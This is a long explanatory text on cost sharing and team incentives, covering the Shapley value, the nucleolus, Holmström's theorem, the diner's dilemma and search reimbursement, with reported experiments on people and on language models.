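If C pays *c*, it saves 100 − *c*. A and B pay the other 150 − *c*, so as a pair they save 70 − (150 − *c*) = *c* − 80. These two savings add up to 20 whatever C pays, so the smaller one is at most 10, and it reaches 10 only if C pays 90. The same calculation gives a sum of 30 for A and the pair of B and C, and 40 for B and the pair of A and C. The sum is smallest for C and the pair of A and B, so the nucleolus fixes C's payment first, at 90.

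A and B now divide the remaining 60. If A pays *a*, it saves 40 − *a*, while B and C together save *a* − 10. Both savings are 15 when A pays 25, and any other payment makes one of them smaller. B therefore pays 35, and the nucleolus is 25, 35 and 90 for A, B and C.

| Coalition | Saving with equal savings | Saving with the Shapley value | Saving with the nucleolus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.67 | 16.67 | 15 |
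| B | 16.67 | 21.67 | 25 |
| C | 16.67 | 11.67 | 10 |
| A and B | 3.33 | 8.33 | 10 |
| A and C | 23.33 | 18.33 | 15 |
| B and C | 13.33 | 13.33 | 15 |

With the Shapley value, A and B are the worst-treated coalition, saving only 8.33 compared with working as a pair. The nucleolus raises this saving to 10. It protects coalitions with good alternatives, not necessarily those whose members have the greatest need, and here C has the largest bill but saves the least.

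The two rules differ here only because A and C could save 10 as a pair. This saving lowers the Shapley payments of A and C by 1.67 each and raises B's by 3.33. The saving doesn't affect the nucleolus, because other coalitions already determine it. If A and C could save nothing as a pair, the Shapley value would equal the nucleolus, which is 25, 35 and 90.

The nucleolus is always in the core when the core is not empty, because a core split is one in which no coalition's saving is negative. With the overrun to 165, the nucleolus charges are 28.75, 38.75 and 97.50, so A and B together pay 67.50, which is within their limit of 70. The nucleolus also gives a split when the core is empty. In the 60/70/120 example with three identical agents, each pays 40.

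But the nucleolus is not additive. If the team splits the cost of the road separately, A and B pay 15 each for it, and the nucleolus splits the other 120 into 10, 25 and 85. The totals are then 25, 40 and 85, so B pays 5 more and C pays 5 less than on a single bill. Accountants who decide what counts as a separate item can therefore shift costs between agents.

The nucleolus split also depends on whether the team measures savings in absolute terms or as a proportion of what each coalition would pay on its own. A saving of 10 means more to a coalition that would pay 70 than to one that would pay 140. *An Application of Game Theory* recommends the proportional nucleolus for dividing an insurance company's operating costs.

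### The airport runway rule

For some simple cost tables, we can compute the Shapley value without listing orders of arrival. In 1973, Stephen Littlechild and Guillermo Owen studied how to charge aircraft for a runway when larger aircraft need a longer one. Suppose four aircraft land once each and need runways that cost 8, 11, 13 and 18. A coalition's stand-alone cost is the cost of the runway its largest aircraft needs, so the cost for all four is 18.

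The runway then consists of four stretches that cost 8, 3, 2 and 5. All four aircraft need the first stretch and pay 2 each. Three need the second and pay 1 each, two need the third and pay 1 each, and the largest by itself pays 5 for the last. The totals of 2, 3, 4 and 9 are the Shapley value.

The axioms explain why this works. Additivity lets us split the cost of each stretch separately, symmetry makes the aircraft that need a stretch pay equally for it, and the null-agent axiom exempts the aircraft that don't need it. For the same reason, dividing the cost of each power line equally among the towns that use it gives the Shapley value.

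The nucleolus would charge the three smaller aircraft 3.25 each and the largest 8.25. Every coalition would save at least 3.25, compared with a minimum of 2 under the Shapley value. But it would be hard to explain to the owner of the smallest aircraft why they should pay as much as the owner of an aircraft that needs a runway costing 13.

### Larger teams

Ten agents can arrive in 3,628,800 orders, and the 18 Swedish municipalities in about 6.4 quadrillion. Grouping the orders by coalition reduces the work, but computing the Shapley value still requires the stand-alone cost of every coalition. The usual way to find the nucleolus is to solve a series of linear programs, which generally have a condition for every coalition.

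One can estimate the Shapley value by drawing orders at random and averaging the cost each agent adds. In the cost table, the typical error in A's payment is about 1.4 after 100 draws and 0.14 after 10,000. The estimated payments always add up to the full cost, because the added costs do so in every order. A thousand orders of 18 municipalities require at most 17,001 of the 262,143 cost figures. That is still far too many for engineers to work out, but it is manageable if a program can calculate each cost quickly.

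Sampling is riskier for the nucleolus, because a single coalition that the sample misses may be the worst treated.

Young and colleagues also consider a shortcut from water planning, the separable costs–remaining benefits method. Each agent first pays what it adds to the cost of serving the others. In the cost table, these amounts are 10, 20 and 80, which leaves 40 unpaid. If each agent's benefit is at least its stand-alone cost, the agents divide the 40 in proportion to what they could still save, which is 30, 40 and 20. They pay 23.33, 37.78 and 88.89 in total, very close to the Shapley value. For 18 municipalities, the method needs only 37 cost figures, but it ignores every group of 2 to 16 municipalities, any of which might do better by leaving.

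### What outside judges choose

Axioms can show what a rule implies, but not whether people find the result fair. In *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, de Clippel and Rozen (2020) tested this by asking 286 people at Brown University to divide money among three recipients. These judges saw what each pair and the full group could earn, and a recipient alone could earn nothing. The judges received a dollar per decision whatever they chose, so they had no stake in the division.

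In one version of the experiment, the recipients earned the amounts by answering quiz questions, and in another they received them at random. In a third, the recipients were imaginary musicians. One trio could earn $900 together, while its duos could earn $800 (musicians 1 and 2), $600 (1 and 3) and $400 (2 and 3). The Shapley value is $400, $300 and $200 for musicians 1, 2 and 3. The nucleolus, which is also the only core split, is $500, $300 and $100. On average the judges gave about $374, $296 and $231, which is between the Shapley value and an equal split.

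The same pattern held across the games. After excluding 12 judges who divided unequally even when the recipients were interchangeable, de Clippel and Rozen found that a mixture of the two splits closely matched the averages. The weight on the Shapley value was 0.37 in both the quiz and the random version, and 0.61 for the musicians. Whether the recipients had earned the amounts apparently made no difference, although the judges knew little about how hard the quiz was. For the saving of 50 in the cost table, a weight of 0.37 gives payments of about 23.3, 41.5 and 85.2, which is a core split.

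Individual judges differed widely. When the weight could take only four values from 0 to 1, an equal split best described 38 percent of the judges in the quiz version, and the pure Shapley value only 5 percent. In the musicians version, each best described about 20 percent. The nucleolus best described fewer than 10 percent in every version. The judges also rejected the null-agent axiom. In the quiz version, they gave a recipient who added nothing to any group an average of $11.34 out of $60.

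These games leave out what agents can achieve alone, which matters in most cost problems. d'Eon and Larson included it in two experiments with 75 and 74 online workers, and found that judges gave it much more weight than the Shapley value does. In two of their games, the Shapley value was 30, 15 and 15 out of 60 gold pieces. In one, the players differed only in what they could earn alone (40, 10 and 10), and 14 of the 75 judges gave them roughly those amounts. In the other, part of the difference came from what pairs could earn, and only 3 judges gave those amounts.

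Again, few judges gave nothing to a player who added nothing. The judges also violated additivity. In 42 percent of comparisons, they changed their division when every player's solo earnings rose by the same amount, even though such a rise leaves the Shapley value unchanged.

Both studies concern rewards, and d'Eon and Larson suggest that people may divide costs differently. Their story about an online video game may also have encouraged equal splits, since one participant said that players usually share loot evenly. Still, the results give little reason to expect outsiders to choose the nucleolus unprompted. The Shapley value comes closer to the splits they choose, but it is less equal than many people would like.

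### Which rule to use, and when to use neither

The Shapley value suits agents that can't easily leave, such as divisions of a firm or aircraft at the only nearby airport. It bases each agent's payment on the costs that agent adds, and itemising the bill differently doesn't change the payments. The nucleolus is better when agents might leave. It also tolerates larger errors in the cost estimates. Suppose A and B could work as a pair for 61, not the estimated 70. They would stay under the nucleolus, where they pay 60 together, but leave under the Shapley value, where they pay 61.67.

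Both rules also split the cost when teamwork saves nothing. Suppose two agents would pay 40 and 60 alone but 120 in total together, because coordination takes time. Under either rule they pay 50 and 70, so each pays 10 more than it would alone. The team should therefore check whether working separately or in smaller groups would be cheaper before applying a rule.

In a recent example, *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models on 32 puzzles that a single model could usually solve. Two copies of a model each saw part of the puzzle and had to exchange messages. On average, the pairs scored 28 percent lower than one copy with all the information. The loss was 44 percent on spatial puzzles, 24 percent on relationship puzzles and 15 percent on puzzles such as scheduling. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better in pairs, and only on the scheduling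 type.

Most of the loss came from working through conversation, since a single model that received both partial views kept at least 93 percent of its score. Instructions to cite sources, ask questions, combine both views and recheck the answer recovered about 38 percent of the loss. One model could solve most of the puzzles alone, so a partner had little to contribute, but a partner may help more on larger jobs. More capable models lost less, so newer ones may do better than those tested.

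Sun and colleagues also calculated Shapley values for pairs of different models. GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4.1 nano together scored 0.756 out of 1, which the Shapley value splits into 0.668 for GPT-5 and 0.088 for nano. But two copies of GPT-5 scored 0.932, so replacing nano with a second GPT-5 would have helped more than any division of the credit.

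## Why a fair split breaks down when the team works together once

The Shapley value and the nucleolus divide a cost or result that is already known. In the effort game, the result depends on how many agents work, which the split influences. The three agents are interchangeable, so both rules give each a third. The equal split is also in the core if everyone works. Even if agents could leave and keep producing 60 each, a coalition of *k* agents would earn 30*k* on its own, the same as it gets in the team.

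The equal split passes every test so far. But if the agents have only one chance to work together, and each cares only about its own payoff, nobody works, so there is nothing to divide.

### Why each agent shirks

An agent that works adds 60 to the result and gets back a third of that, or 20. Its effort costs 30, so working leaves it 10 worse off whatever the others do.

| Other agents working | Payoff from working | Payoff from shirking |
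|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 30 | 40 |

All three therefore shirk and get 0. Trust doesn't solve this, because an agent gets more by shirking even when it is certain the other two will work.

An agent with share *s* gets back 60*s* of what it adds, so it works only if *s* is at least one half, and at exactly one half it is indifferent. At most two of the three agents can have a share that large. If A and B get half each, they may both work and end up with 30 each, while C does not work and gets nothing. The team's total gain is then 60 instead of 90.

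A cleverer formula doesn't help either. Suppose the team can choose any payments for each result, as long as they add up to that result. When all three work, the result is 180. When one shirks, it is 120, and nobody can tell who shirked. To deter all three, the team must cut each agent's payment by at least 30 when the result falls to 120. Those cuts would total at least 90, but the payments must fall by exactly 60 in total to match the result.

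By the same reasoning, if every agent's work adds the same amount, a split can keep them all working only if that amount is at least the team's total effort. In the effort game, equal shares would keep everyone working if each agent added 90.

When effort costs differ, the shares that keep everyone working can give the largest gain to the agent whose work is worth least after subtracting its cost. Suppose each agent still adds 60, but working costs A 10, B 15 and C 30. A suitable split exists because these costs total 55, less than the 60 each agent adds. A needs at least a sixth of the result, B a quarter and C a half, or 30, 45 and 90 out of 180. However the team divides the remaining 15, C is at least 60 better off after its effort, while B is at most 45 better off and A at most 35. Yet C's work is worth only 30 more than it costs, compared with 45 for B and 50 for A.

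### Holmström's theorem

In the effort game, a large enough contribution per agent would solve the problem. Bengt Holmström proved in 1982 that this no longer works when agents can choose any amount of effort. If payments depend only on the joint result and always add up to it, then the efficient effort levels, which maximise the result minus everyone's effort costs, are not a Nash equilibrium for any team of two or more.

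At the efficient level of effort, the last bit of an agent's effort adds exactly as much to the team's result as it costs the agent. The agent will work that hard only if it receives the full value of what it adds, one euro for each extra euro of result. A team of three would therefore have to pay out three euros for every extra euro it earned, but budget balance allows it to pay out only one.

For example, let the result equal the agents' total effort, and let an effort of *a* cost the agent *a*²/2. At that effort, a little more costs *a* per unit and adds 1 per unit to the result, so the efficient effort is 1. If three agents with equal shares all choose 1, the result is 3 and each gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. But each agent receives only a third of what it adds, so it will stop at an effort of one third. The result is then 1, and each agent gets 1/3 − 1/18, or about 0.28.

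| Team size | Effort per agent | Joint result | Payoff per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |

A larger team produces no more than one agent alone, because each newcomer's effort only replaces effort that the others withdraw. Each member of the team of three would do better alone. Teamwork here would be worthwhile only if it made effort considerably more productive.

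Unequal fixed shares would not help. Each agent's effort equals its share, so total effort is always 1, and equal shares minimize the total cost of that effort. The fairest split is therefore also the best fixed split in this example, but it still loses 44 percent of the possible gain.

Border calls the short argument a "fake proof" because it covers only payments that change smoothly with the result, while a team might prefer a bonus for reaching a target. The full proof covers such bonuses too, by the same counting as in the effort game. Suppose all three agents choose an effort of 1, and one of them cuts back to 0.99. This saves that agent 0.00995 and lowers the result by 0.01. Since nobody knows who cut back, deterring all three would require each payment to fall by at least 0.00995, or nearly 0.03 in total. The result falls by only 0.01, so at least one agent loses too little to be deterred.

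Jumps in the payments don't solve this problem, as a target with forfeits shows. If B and C have to hand their shares to A whenever the result falls below 3, they have good reason to work, but A has good reason to keep the result just below 3, at 2.99 for example.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that effort is hidden. If the agents can see what each of them did, they can pay each one for its own contribution. The theorem also assumes a single measure of the result, but *Joint Production in Teams* considers results with several dimensions, such as quantity and quality. When each of three agents chooses one effort level, two measures are generally enough for a split to be both budget balanced and efficient, even if effort is hidden. Two agents need three measures. With enough measures, the team can identify, for almost any shortfall, at least one agent that could not have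 caused it alone. The team can then fine the others and pay the fines to that agent.

Budget balance is the other main assumption. *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016) describes a single agent who in effect rents the business for a fixed fee and keeps whatever it earns. If that agent doesn't mind risk, it chooses the efficient effort because it keeps all of any extra earnings. Three agents can't each receive all of the same earnings unless money comes from outside or some of the result leaves the team. Letting some of the result leave the team makes it possible to penalize the whole team. An outsider who benefits from the job can also pay a prize for completing it, as in *Slack and Budget Breaking in Threshold Team Production* (2026).

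The theorem also assumes that agents care only about the average amount of money they get, not about risk. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) drops this assumption. When the result falls short, the team fines one agent at random and gives the money to the others. The payments still add up to the result, but an agent that shirks now faces a lottery. If agents dislike risk enough, or the fines can be large enough, this threat makes efficient effort an equilibrium.

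### The diner's dilemma

Agents can also free-ride by spending too much. Suppose three diners agree to split a restaurant bill equally. A simple dish costs 20 and is worth 30 to the person eating it, while a fancy dish costs 50 and is worth 50. Anyone eating alone would order the simple dish and be 10 better off.

When the three share the bill, a diner who orders the fancy dish instead of the simple one adds 30 to the total but only 10 to their own payment. Each diner values the fancy dish 20 more than the simple one, so each orders it whatever the others choose. Each then pays 50 for a meal worth 50 and gains nothing. If all three had ordered the simple dish, each would have been 10 better off.

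Economists call this the diner's dilemma. Each diner receives the whole benefit of the fancy dish and bears a third of its cost, whereas an agent in the effort game bears the whole cost of its work and receives a third of the benefit. Nobody can complain about the split, since everyone ate the same dish and pays the same amount, but they had already wasted money by ordering the fancy dish.

Gneezy, Haruvy and Yafe (2004), in *The inefficiency of splitting the bill*, tested this in a restaurant. According to Robinson's (2007) interview with Gneezy, the diners sat in groups of six strangers and wrote down their orders without consulting each other. Four groups paid individually, four split the bill and two ate for free. The average order was 37 shekels for diners who paid for themselves, 51 for those who split the bill and 82 for those who ate for free, according to an account by the economist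 Tim Harford quoted in My Money Blog's *Do You Spend More at Restaurants When Splitting The Bill?*

So splitting the bill raised orders by 38 percent. This could have happened even if the diners cared about their companions, as long as they cared more about their food. A small follow-up tested whether concern for companions affected what diners ordered. Some diners paid only a sixth of their own bill, and the experimenters covered the rest. An extra dish cost these diners as little as it would in a six-way split, but it cost their companions nothing. They ordered about as much as the diners who split the bill, which suggests that the cost to companions had little effect on orders.

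Gneezy and colleagues report that diners generally preferred paying individually to splitting the bill. When they had to split it, they minimized their own losses, as Nash equilibrium predicts.

Gneezy told Robinson that friends who meet repeatedly would probably behave differently, because anyone who orders too much today will pay for someone else's expensive meal next time. The evidence is mixed. In *When Sharing Is Not Caring*, Yaniv (2017) observed that real groups of diners who split the bill evenly also consumed more. These groups chose how to pay, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of group that likes to split. In a controlled follow-up, diners knew that a random draw after ordering would decide how they paid, and the difference disappeared. Diners seem to respond to the price they expect when they order.

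### When the team negotiates only once

In these examples, the agents know the split before they act. If they must first agree on a split and negotiate only once, each has a reason to demand as much as it can get.

The simplest case is the ultimatum game, in which one side proposes a division and the other accepts or rejects it. If the offer is rejected, neither side gets anything. Bornstein and Yaniv's *Individual and Group Behavior in the Ultimatum Game* compares how individuals and groups of three play the game. In the cost table, A and B can save 30 as a pair. If A can make a single final offer, it can propose that B pay 59 and A pay 11. B would pay 60 alone, so it gains by accepting. If B makes the offer instead, it can propose that A pay 39 and B pay 31.

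People often reject unfair offers, but an agent that cares only about its own payoff has no reason to if the team works together only once, because refusing can't win it a better offer later. The split then depends mostly on who makes the final offer.

Suppose instead that both agents name the saving they want at the same time, and the deal fails if their demands add up to more than 30. Every exact division of the 30 is a Nash equilibrium. If A demands 25, for example, B does best by demanding 5. But both demanding the full 30 and getting nothing is also an equilibrium, since neither gains by lowering its demand alone.

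As with reported benefits, agents can lower their charge by understating their stand-alone costs, which are what they would pay without the team. Suppose A, B and C agree to divide the savings equally, and only C knows that its stand-alone cost is 100. If C claims a cost of 85, the apparent saving shrinks from 50 to 35, and C pays 73.33 instead of 83.33. The others can do the same. If all three understate their costs by 20, the claimed costs of 20, 40 and 80 add up to 140. That is less than the joint cost of 150, so the team may never form, although it would have saved 50.

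Holmström faced a version of this problem in an early job at Ahlstrom, a Finnish conglomerate with 20 to 30 factories. He had to collect data for a model to help headquarters divide investment money among the factories. People at the factories wanted to know which numbers would get their own plans funded. After some months he concluded that the project was misguided, partly because he could not trust the data.

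### Language models in Holmström's situation

All these predictions concern agents that pursue their own payoff. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tests whether language models behave this way. In its Dialogue Moral Hazard Game, each agent must choose among several options without knowing which one is unsafe. Another agent can find out and post a warning, but doing so costs that agent a fee *k* and means giving up a small task of its own worth 0.35.

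One experiment isolated the decision to pay. The partner followed a script, so the team succeeded if the model paid and failed if it didn't. Success was worth 1 in total, and the model received a share α of it. Paying was therefore profitable for the model only if

α > 0.35 + *k*.

With a fee of 0.15, the threshold is one half, as in the effort game. The fees ranged from 0 to 0.40, so paying never cost more than 0.75 and was always worthwhile for the team as a whole.

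Malenfant gave five models their own payoff as the objective and recorded 3,015 decisions by each, across 67 combinations of fee and share. The table shows the percentage of decisions in which each model paid. "Just below" and "just above" mean that the share was 0.05 below or above the threshold.

| Model | Just below threshold | At threshold | Just above threshold | All unprofitable cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
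| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 68.9 | 100 | 0 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0 | 2.7 | 99.8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8 | 100 | 100 | 46.3 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 66.9 | 79.3 | 99.3 | 70.2 |
| Fable 5 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 | 97.9 |

Sol and Nemotron behaved almost exactly as the theory predicts. On average, they began to pay at a share within about 0.02 of the threshold, and neither ever paid at a loss. Opus also switched close to the threshold, but it often paid when its share was much smaller, where paying cost it more. Fable paid almost every time.

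The models that paid at a loss had not misread the payoffs. When asked separately which choice paid more, four of the models were always right and Nemotron was right 99.7 percent of the time. Fable typically acknowledged that paying would cost it 0.05 and then refused to let another agent choose an unsafe option for so small a gain. The word "unsafe" matters because an agent that shirks in the effort game only makes the others poorer, and a model that pays to prevent something described as unsafe may not pay to raise its colleagues' income.

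In a second experiment, Malenfant removed the script and let the agents play the whole game with equal shares. Each agent earned 0.15 if its own final choice was correct and another 0.50 if both agents chose correctly. If both paid the fee, each could earn 0.65 − *k*, compared with 0.35 if neither did, so both were better off paying if the fee was below 0.30. But above 0.15, an agent whose partner paid could gain by not paying. Fees between 0.15 and 0.30 therefore put the agents in the same position as in the effort game.

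In this set-up Sol, which had never paid at a loss before, paid 98.9 percent of the time at a fee of 0.15 and still 70 percent at 0.30, although each agent would have gained by keeping its money. Fable, which had almost always paid before, did so only 5.6 percent of the time at 0.15. A model's behaviour in one set-up is evidently a poor guide to its behaviour in another.

In the second experiment, unlike in the effort game, one agent's fee was wasted if another didn't pay, because the 0.50 required every agent to choose correctly. At a fee of 0.10, an agent with one partner can expect to profit from paying only if it thinks that partner is at least 90 percent likely to pay. In a team of ten, it has to think each of the other nine is nearly 99 percent likely to pay. Opus paid 90 percent of the time in teams of two but only 14.7 percent of the time in teams of ten, where Sol still paid 96 percent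 of the time.

The theorem still holds, since it assumes self-interested agents and Fable plainly wasn't one in the first experiment. Whoever designs a split has to check whether that assumption fits the particular agents involved. The check matters most in mixed teams. Suppose A always works in the effort game, and B and C care only about their own payoffs, so they don't work. The result is 60, and equal shares give each agent 20. B and C keep all of their shares, while A subsidizes them and ends up 10 worse off than if nobody had worked.

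### How free-riding shows in practice

Free-riding is easy to miss because it doesn't necessarily cause a dispute about the shares. Everyone still receives the agreed fraction, but the result is smaller than it could have been. The missing effort may not look like laziness either, since it may be a check nobody made or a warning nobody passed on. Holmström warns against taking "effort" literally, and his examples include a lawyer serving a client and a doctor treating a patient.

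It can also be a lack of caution. *Autodeleveraging (2025)* gives the examples of insurance pools and centrally cleared derivatives, where members share one another's losses. This protects each member from bad luck, but it also means a careless member bears only part of the damage it causes.

Business partnerships face the problem directly, because the partners do the work and divide all the profit. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmström argued that this puts them at a disadvantage against firms whose owners are partly separate from the workers. An owner who doesn't share the work can use a pay scheme that pays the workers more or less in total than the team earns.

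Many partnerships nevertheless split profits in fixed shares. *Robust Incentives for Teams* (Dai and Toikka, 2017) offers a reason. Suppose a firm pays a bonus to whichever of two agents produces more. An agent can win it by working harder, but also by refusing to help the other or claiming credit for the other's work. If whoever writes the contract doesn't know everything the agents could do, fixed shares give the best guaranteed result of any budget-balanced scheme, because one agent can't raise its own pay by lowering another's. Fixed shares don't stop free-riding, though, and Dai and Toikka conclude that only sufficiently profitable teams are worth forming.

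When a team has fixed shares and each agent chooses only whether to work, a simple test is to divide each agent's effort cost by what its work adds, then sum the results. If the sum is more than 1, no fixed split will keep everyone working in a single round. Suppose the partners in a business split the profit equally, and each can do a job that costs it 1,900 in time and adds 8,000 to the profit. With four partners, the sum is 0.95. Each gets back 2,000 of what it adds, so all four work and each is 6,100 better off. If a fifth joins on the same terms, the sum rises to 1.19. Each partner would now get back only 1,600 of what it adds, so all five stop working, even though the fifth partner's work would add more than four times what it costs.

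## Repairing incentives in a single encounter

A team that will never work together again can't punish shirking later, so it has to set the payments beforehand so that each agent gains by doing its part. It can do this in several ways, each with a drawback, and the choice depends largely on what the team can observe.

### Reimbursing an agent that buys for the team

In the simplest case, one agent does all the work and the others reimburse it. *Efficiency and Fairness in Team Search with Self-Interested Agents* (Rochlin, Aumann and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of twenty medical students who need one copy of a textbook. A new copy costs $360, but a student can find a used one for $70 with $20 worth of effort. Suppose Alice buys the book and the students split the receipt equally. Her share is $18 for a new copy and $3.50 for a used one, so searching would save her $14.50 but take $20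 worth of effort. She therefore buys it new, and the group spends $360. If she had to pay for the book alone, she would search, and the total cost would be $90, including her effort.

Splitting receipts can leave everyone worse off. Suppose the students need twenty such books and each student buys one. If they split all the receipts, nobody searches and each student pays $360. If each paid for the book they bought, it would cost them about $90.

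In the general model, one agent buys a product for a team of *k*. Prices vary randomly from store to store, and each visit takes *c* of the buyer's time or effort. The buyer can return to any store it has visited. It can prove the price with a receipt, but not how long it searched.

A buyer that pays alone should keep searching as long as one more visit saves more than it costs, on average. It stops once it finds a price of *r* or less, where *r* satisfies

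*c* = ∫ (*r* − *y*) *f*(*y*) d*y*, taken over all prices *y* below *r*,

and *f* is the probability density of prices. The number of stores left doesn't affect *r*. At a price below *r*, another visit isn't worth its cost, and it could only lead to a price at which the buyer would stop anyway.

Suppose prices are uniform between 0 and 1, a visit costs 0.02 and there are unlimited stores. On each visit, the buyer finds a price below *r* with probability *r* and then saves *r*/2 on average, so the expected saving is *r*²/2. Setting this equal to the visit cost of 0.02 gives *r* = 0.2. The buyer visits five stores on average, which costs 0.10, and pays an average price of 0.10. The total of 0.20 is the lowest expected cost the team can achieve.

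If four agents split the receipt, the buyer keeps only a quarter of any saving. It now stops when *r*²/8 = 0.02, which gives *r* = 0.4. It visits 2.5 stores on average, spends 0.05 on searching and pays an average price of 0.20, so the total cost rises to 0.25. Each agent pays 0.05 towards the price, but the buyer also bears the 0.05 search cost. It therefore pays 0.10, twice as much as each of the others, although splitting the receipt was meant to treat everyone equally.

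The loss grows with the size of the team. As long as the buyer still searches, splitting the receipt multiplies the lowest possible cost by (*k* + 1)/(2√*k*), which is 1.25 for four agents, 2.13 for sixteen and 5.05 for a hundred. Rochlin and colleagues conclude that the loss has no upper limit, although a very large loss requires both a large team and a very low search cost. At a search cost of 0.02, for example, a buyer for a hundred agents takes the first price it sees, so the total cost is 0.52, 2.6 times the minimum.

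The unfairness has no upper limit either. That buyer bears 0.025 on average, including its single visit, while each of the others pays 0.005.

### Equal expected costs and equal actual costs

The team could try to compensate the buyer by reimbursing more of the receipt. In the four-agent example, expected costs are equal if the others reimburse six sevenths of the price. But the buyer then cares even less about the price and stops at 0.53. Each agent bears an expected cost of 0.076, and the total is 0.30.

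A better solution is to pay the buyer a fixed amount whatever the receipt shows. The buyer then keeps everything it saves, so it searches as carefully as if it were paying alone. Rochlin and colleagues set the payment at (*k* − 1)/*k* of the lowest expected cost, which is 0.15 here. The buyer spends 0.20 on average and receives 0.05 from each of the other three, so all four have an expected cost of 0.05. In the textbook example, the payment would be $85.50, and each student's cost would be $4.50 instead of the $18 most of them pay when they split the receipt.

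With four agents, only the buyer gains from this change, because the others pay 0.05 under either rule. In larger teams, the others gain too. In a team of two or three, the others pay less if the team splits the receipt, so they may object to a fixed payment.

A fixed payment equalizes expected costs, which Rochlin and colleagues call ex-ante fairness, but it doesn't equalize actual costs (ex-post fairness). If the buyer finds a price of 0.05 in the first store, it spends 0.07 and makes a profit of 0.08 after the reimbursement. If it finds a price of 0.18 in the tenth store, it spends 0.38 and pays 0.23 after the reimbursement. The others pay 0.05 each in both cases. The buyer searches ten or more stores about 13 percent of the time.

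People often care more about what they actually paid than about averages, which may be why they split receipts. But no rule based on receipts can always make actual costs equal, because people can get the same receipt after one visit or ten.

The team can reduce the difference by combining the two methods, splitting the receipt equally and adding a bonus if the price is no higher than the efficient stopping price. Here the bonus is 0.075 for a price of 0.2 or less, and the buyer again stops at 0.2. The agents now share the effect of luck on the price, and the buyer alone bears its effect on the length of the search. In the ten-visit case, the buyer pays 0.17 and the others 0.07 each. If the number of stores is limited, though, a buyer that never finds a low price gets no bonus and no compensation for its search. Rochlin and colleagues therefore also consider mixtures of a fixed payment, a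 share of the receipt and a bonus. All can be efficient and fair in expectation, and the mixture that brings the agents' actual costs closest together depends on the search cost, the number of stores and the size of the team.

Rochlin and colleagues also examine compromises that give up some efficiency for more equal actual costs. One splits the receipt and adds a fixed supplement for the search. In the example, a supplement of 0.0375 gives all four agents an expected cost of 0.0625. The buyer stops at 0.4, as it does without the supplement, so the total expected cost is 0.25.

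| Reimbursement | Buyer stops at | Buyer's expected cost | Each other agent's expected cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Three quarters of the receipt | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Six sevenths of the receipt | 0.53 | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0.30 |
| Fixed payment of 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Three quarters of the receipt and a bonus of 0.075 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
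| Three quarters of the receipt and a supplement of 0.0375 | 0.4 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |

Each agent pays 0.0125 more, but the gap between what the buyer and the others actually pay is much smaller. Its standard deviation, a measure of its typical size, is 0.106 with the fixed payment, 0.089 with the bonus and 0.039 with the supplement. The gap shrinks because a buyer that stops sooner has less chance of being unlucky.

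To set a fixed payment, the team has to know roughly what prices are and how much searching costs. If only the buyer knows, it can exaggerate both. The model also assumes a standard product. If quality varied, a buyer with a fixed payment would gain by choosing a cheaper, worse version, so the team would have to specify the quality in advance.

Rochlin and colleagues suggest that when a team needs ten similar goods, one agent should buy them all, because good and bad luck then partly cancel out. Rotating the buyer would also spread the luck, but a team that meets only once may make too few purchases to rotate.

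### A penalty paid to an outsider

A fixed payment works because one agent does all the hidden work and can keep everything its effort adds. In the effort game, three agents do hidden work. By Holmström's theorem, they cannot each receive the full value of what they add if their shares must sum to exactly what the team earns.

The team can avoid this problem by giving up the result when it falls short. For example, each agent could receive 60 if the result is 180, and an outsider could take everything if it is lower.

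| Other agents working | Payoff from working | Payoff from shirking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −30 | 0 |
| 1 | −30 | 0 |
| 2 | 30 | 0 |

If an agent expects the other two to work, it now gains 30 by working. Nobody pays the penalty as long as all three work. Any division of the 180 that gives each agent more than 30 will keep all three working, so the team can also choose its split more freely. With fixed shares, at most two would work.

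The team needs the outsider to make the threat credible. Rasmusen (2005), in *Further Topics in Moral Hazard*, asks whether agents would really discard an output of 99 because the efficient output was 100. In the effort game, if one agent shirks, the output is 120, and all three would rather divide it than discard it. An agent that expects this can shirk and collect 40, so the threat fails. An outsider with a legal claim to the 120 has no reason to let the agents keep it.

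All three shirking is still an equilibrium, because an agent that works alone loses its 30. An agent does better by working only if it believes the other two are more than 50 percent likely to both work. If it thinks they decide independently, each must be at least 71 percent likely to work. In a team of ten with the same payments, the figure is 93 percent. Without the penalty, an agent that works while another shirks may still get something back for its effort, but with the penalty it gets nothing.

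The outsider also profits from failure, receiving 120 if one agent shirks. It could secretly offer that agent 40 to shirk, more than the 30 the agent would gain by working, and keep 80. The other two agents would each lose the effort they put in. Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, use the outsider's moral hazard to explain why such schemes are less common than active supervision, even though they would save the cost of supervising.

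A smaller penalty doesn't remove the temptation to bribe. To deter shirking, each agent's payment must fall by at least 30 when the result drops to 120. If it falls by *d*, the outsider and the agent it bribes together gain 2*d* − 30, which is at least 30, at the expense of the other two agents. The team is safer with an outsider that wants the job done. A customer that would lose more than 30 from an unfinished job has no reason to bribe anyone if *d* is only just above 30, but it might if *d* were 60.

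The penalty works because the smallest shortfall costs every agent its whole payment. But Rasmusen notes that if the result also depends on luck, or if the agents don't know exactly where the cutoff is, slightly less effort makes failure only slightly more likely. Agents then free-ride again, and those that did their part sometimes lose their pay.

This problem is worse in large teams. Suppose luck changes each agent's contribution independently, with a standard deviation of 30. The standard deviation of the joint result is then 52 for three agents and 164 for thirty. A missing contribution of 60 would be noticeable in the small team but hard to detect in the large one. In *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, Rasmusen and Zenger (1990) likewise find that small teams can write more efficient contracts than large ones when an employer sees only the joint output.

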